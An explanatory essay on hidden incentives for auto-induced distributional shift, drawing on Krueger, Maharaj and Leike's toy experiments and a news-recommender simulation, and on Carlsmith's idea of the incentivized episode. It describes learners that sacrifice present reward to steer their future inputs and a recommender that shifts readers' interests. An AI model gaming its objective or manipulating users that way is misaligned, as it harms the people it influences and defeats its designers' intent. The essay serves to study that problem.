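A training setup can reward a model for steering its inputs even when its designers want it only to predict well. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when this happens. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. The paper calls an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* if, with unlimited training, the learner would learn that behaviour more often than by chance, and *hidden* if it wouldn't.

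They built two small tests. In the first, a model predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number's variance drops to zero at the next step. That guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but it lowers the total over the two steps if the first number's variance would otherwise be larger than the error added.

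In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the agent's reward by 0.5 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −0.5. The researchers set the training algorithm to count only the current reward, so they wanted the agent to defect.

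Learners passed both tests under ordinary training. *Population-based training* adds an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. When this loop was added with large populations, the learners often failed, giving up current performance to improve later data. Frequent replacement made failure more likely in the second test.

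The loss and reward functions stayed the same, but under the 2019 definition the base objective had changed, because the outer loop was also selecting between models. It ranked them by their performance at the end of an interval, which depended partly on their earlier moves. A cooperating agent fits the outer loop's criterion but not the one the designers wrote down.

This can also happen without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also used Q-learning, a method that estimates the average reward of each action, and set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, the agent settled on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly gets −0.5 for defecting twice in a row or 0 for cooperating twice in a row. Cooperation therefore looks better than it would if the agent compared both moves after the same previous move.

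A third experiment simulated a news site whose recommendations changed both readers' interests and which readers came back. Models trained with population-based training predicted clicks more accurately and shifted readers' interests further. The simulation guaranteed some shift, so only the difference between training methods counts as evidence. That difference appeared only among models that were more than 60 per cent accurate.

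The researchers also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner wouldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This greatly reduced the unwanted behaviour in the two small tests but did not work well for the news site.

### How far ahead does training look?

The base objective also depends on a span of time, as shown by an agent that cooperates for the sake of the next round. In *Two concepts of an "episode"* (2023), Joe Carlsmith defines that span in two ways. The *intuitive episode* is whatever unit developers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The *incentivized episode* is the period after an action over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimise.

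If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because no update could respond to anything later. It can be much shorter. Suppose that each day an agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Training favours taking the 1 if it responds only to the current day's points, and giving the 10 if it also responds to the next day's. The base objectives differ, even though the rule for scoring a day's points is the same in both cases.

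Developers can easily misjudge this span. Training rewards a language model partly for computations that help it predict later words, so treating each predicted word as a separate episode would make the span too short. Selection between finished models can extend the span further. In one of Carlsmith's examples, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, and the developers keep the agent that does best in the last game. This favours any agent that can sacrifice earlier games to improve its last one. Carlsmith expects such selection often to be weaker than gradient descent.

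A model's goals can extend beyond the incentivized episode. An agent rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes might learn to want as many coins as possible over all time. Carlsmith says that training doesn't directly pressure it to care about later coins, because they never affect an update. One commenter objected that this isn't true by definition, since developers could inspect a model's internals and reward it now for signs that it cares about the distant future. Carlsmith acknowledges a similar case, in which a company rewards decisions that look good for long-term profit, but still counts the goal of long-term profit as extending beyond the episode.

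When a model never stops learning, no final update sets an upper limit on the length of the incentivized episode, but the episode may still be short. Cursor's Composer usually gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a fault that the edit causes a year later doesn't change the reward. Cursor expects future versions to work for hours before a user responds, which would lengthen the period that the reward covers even if the standard for a good edit stayed the same.
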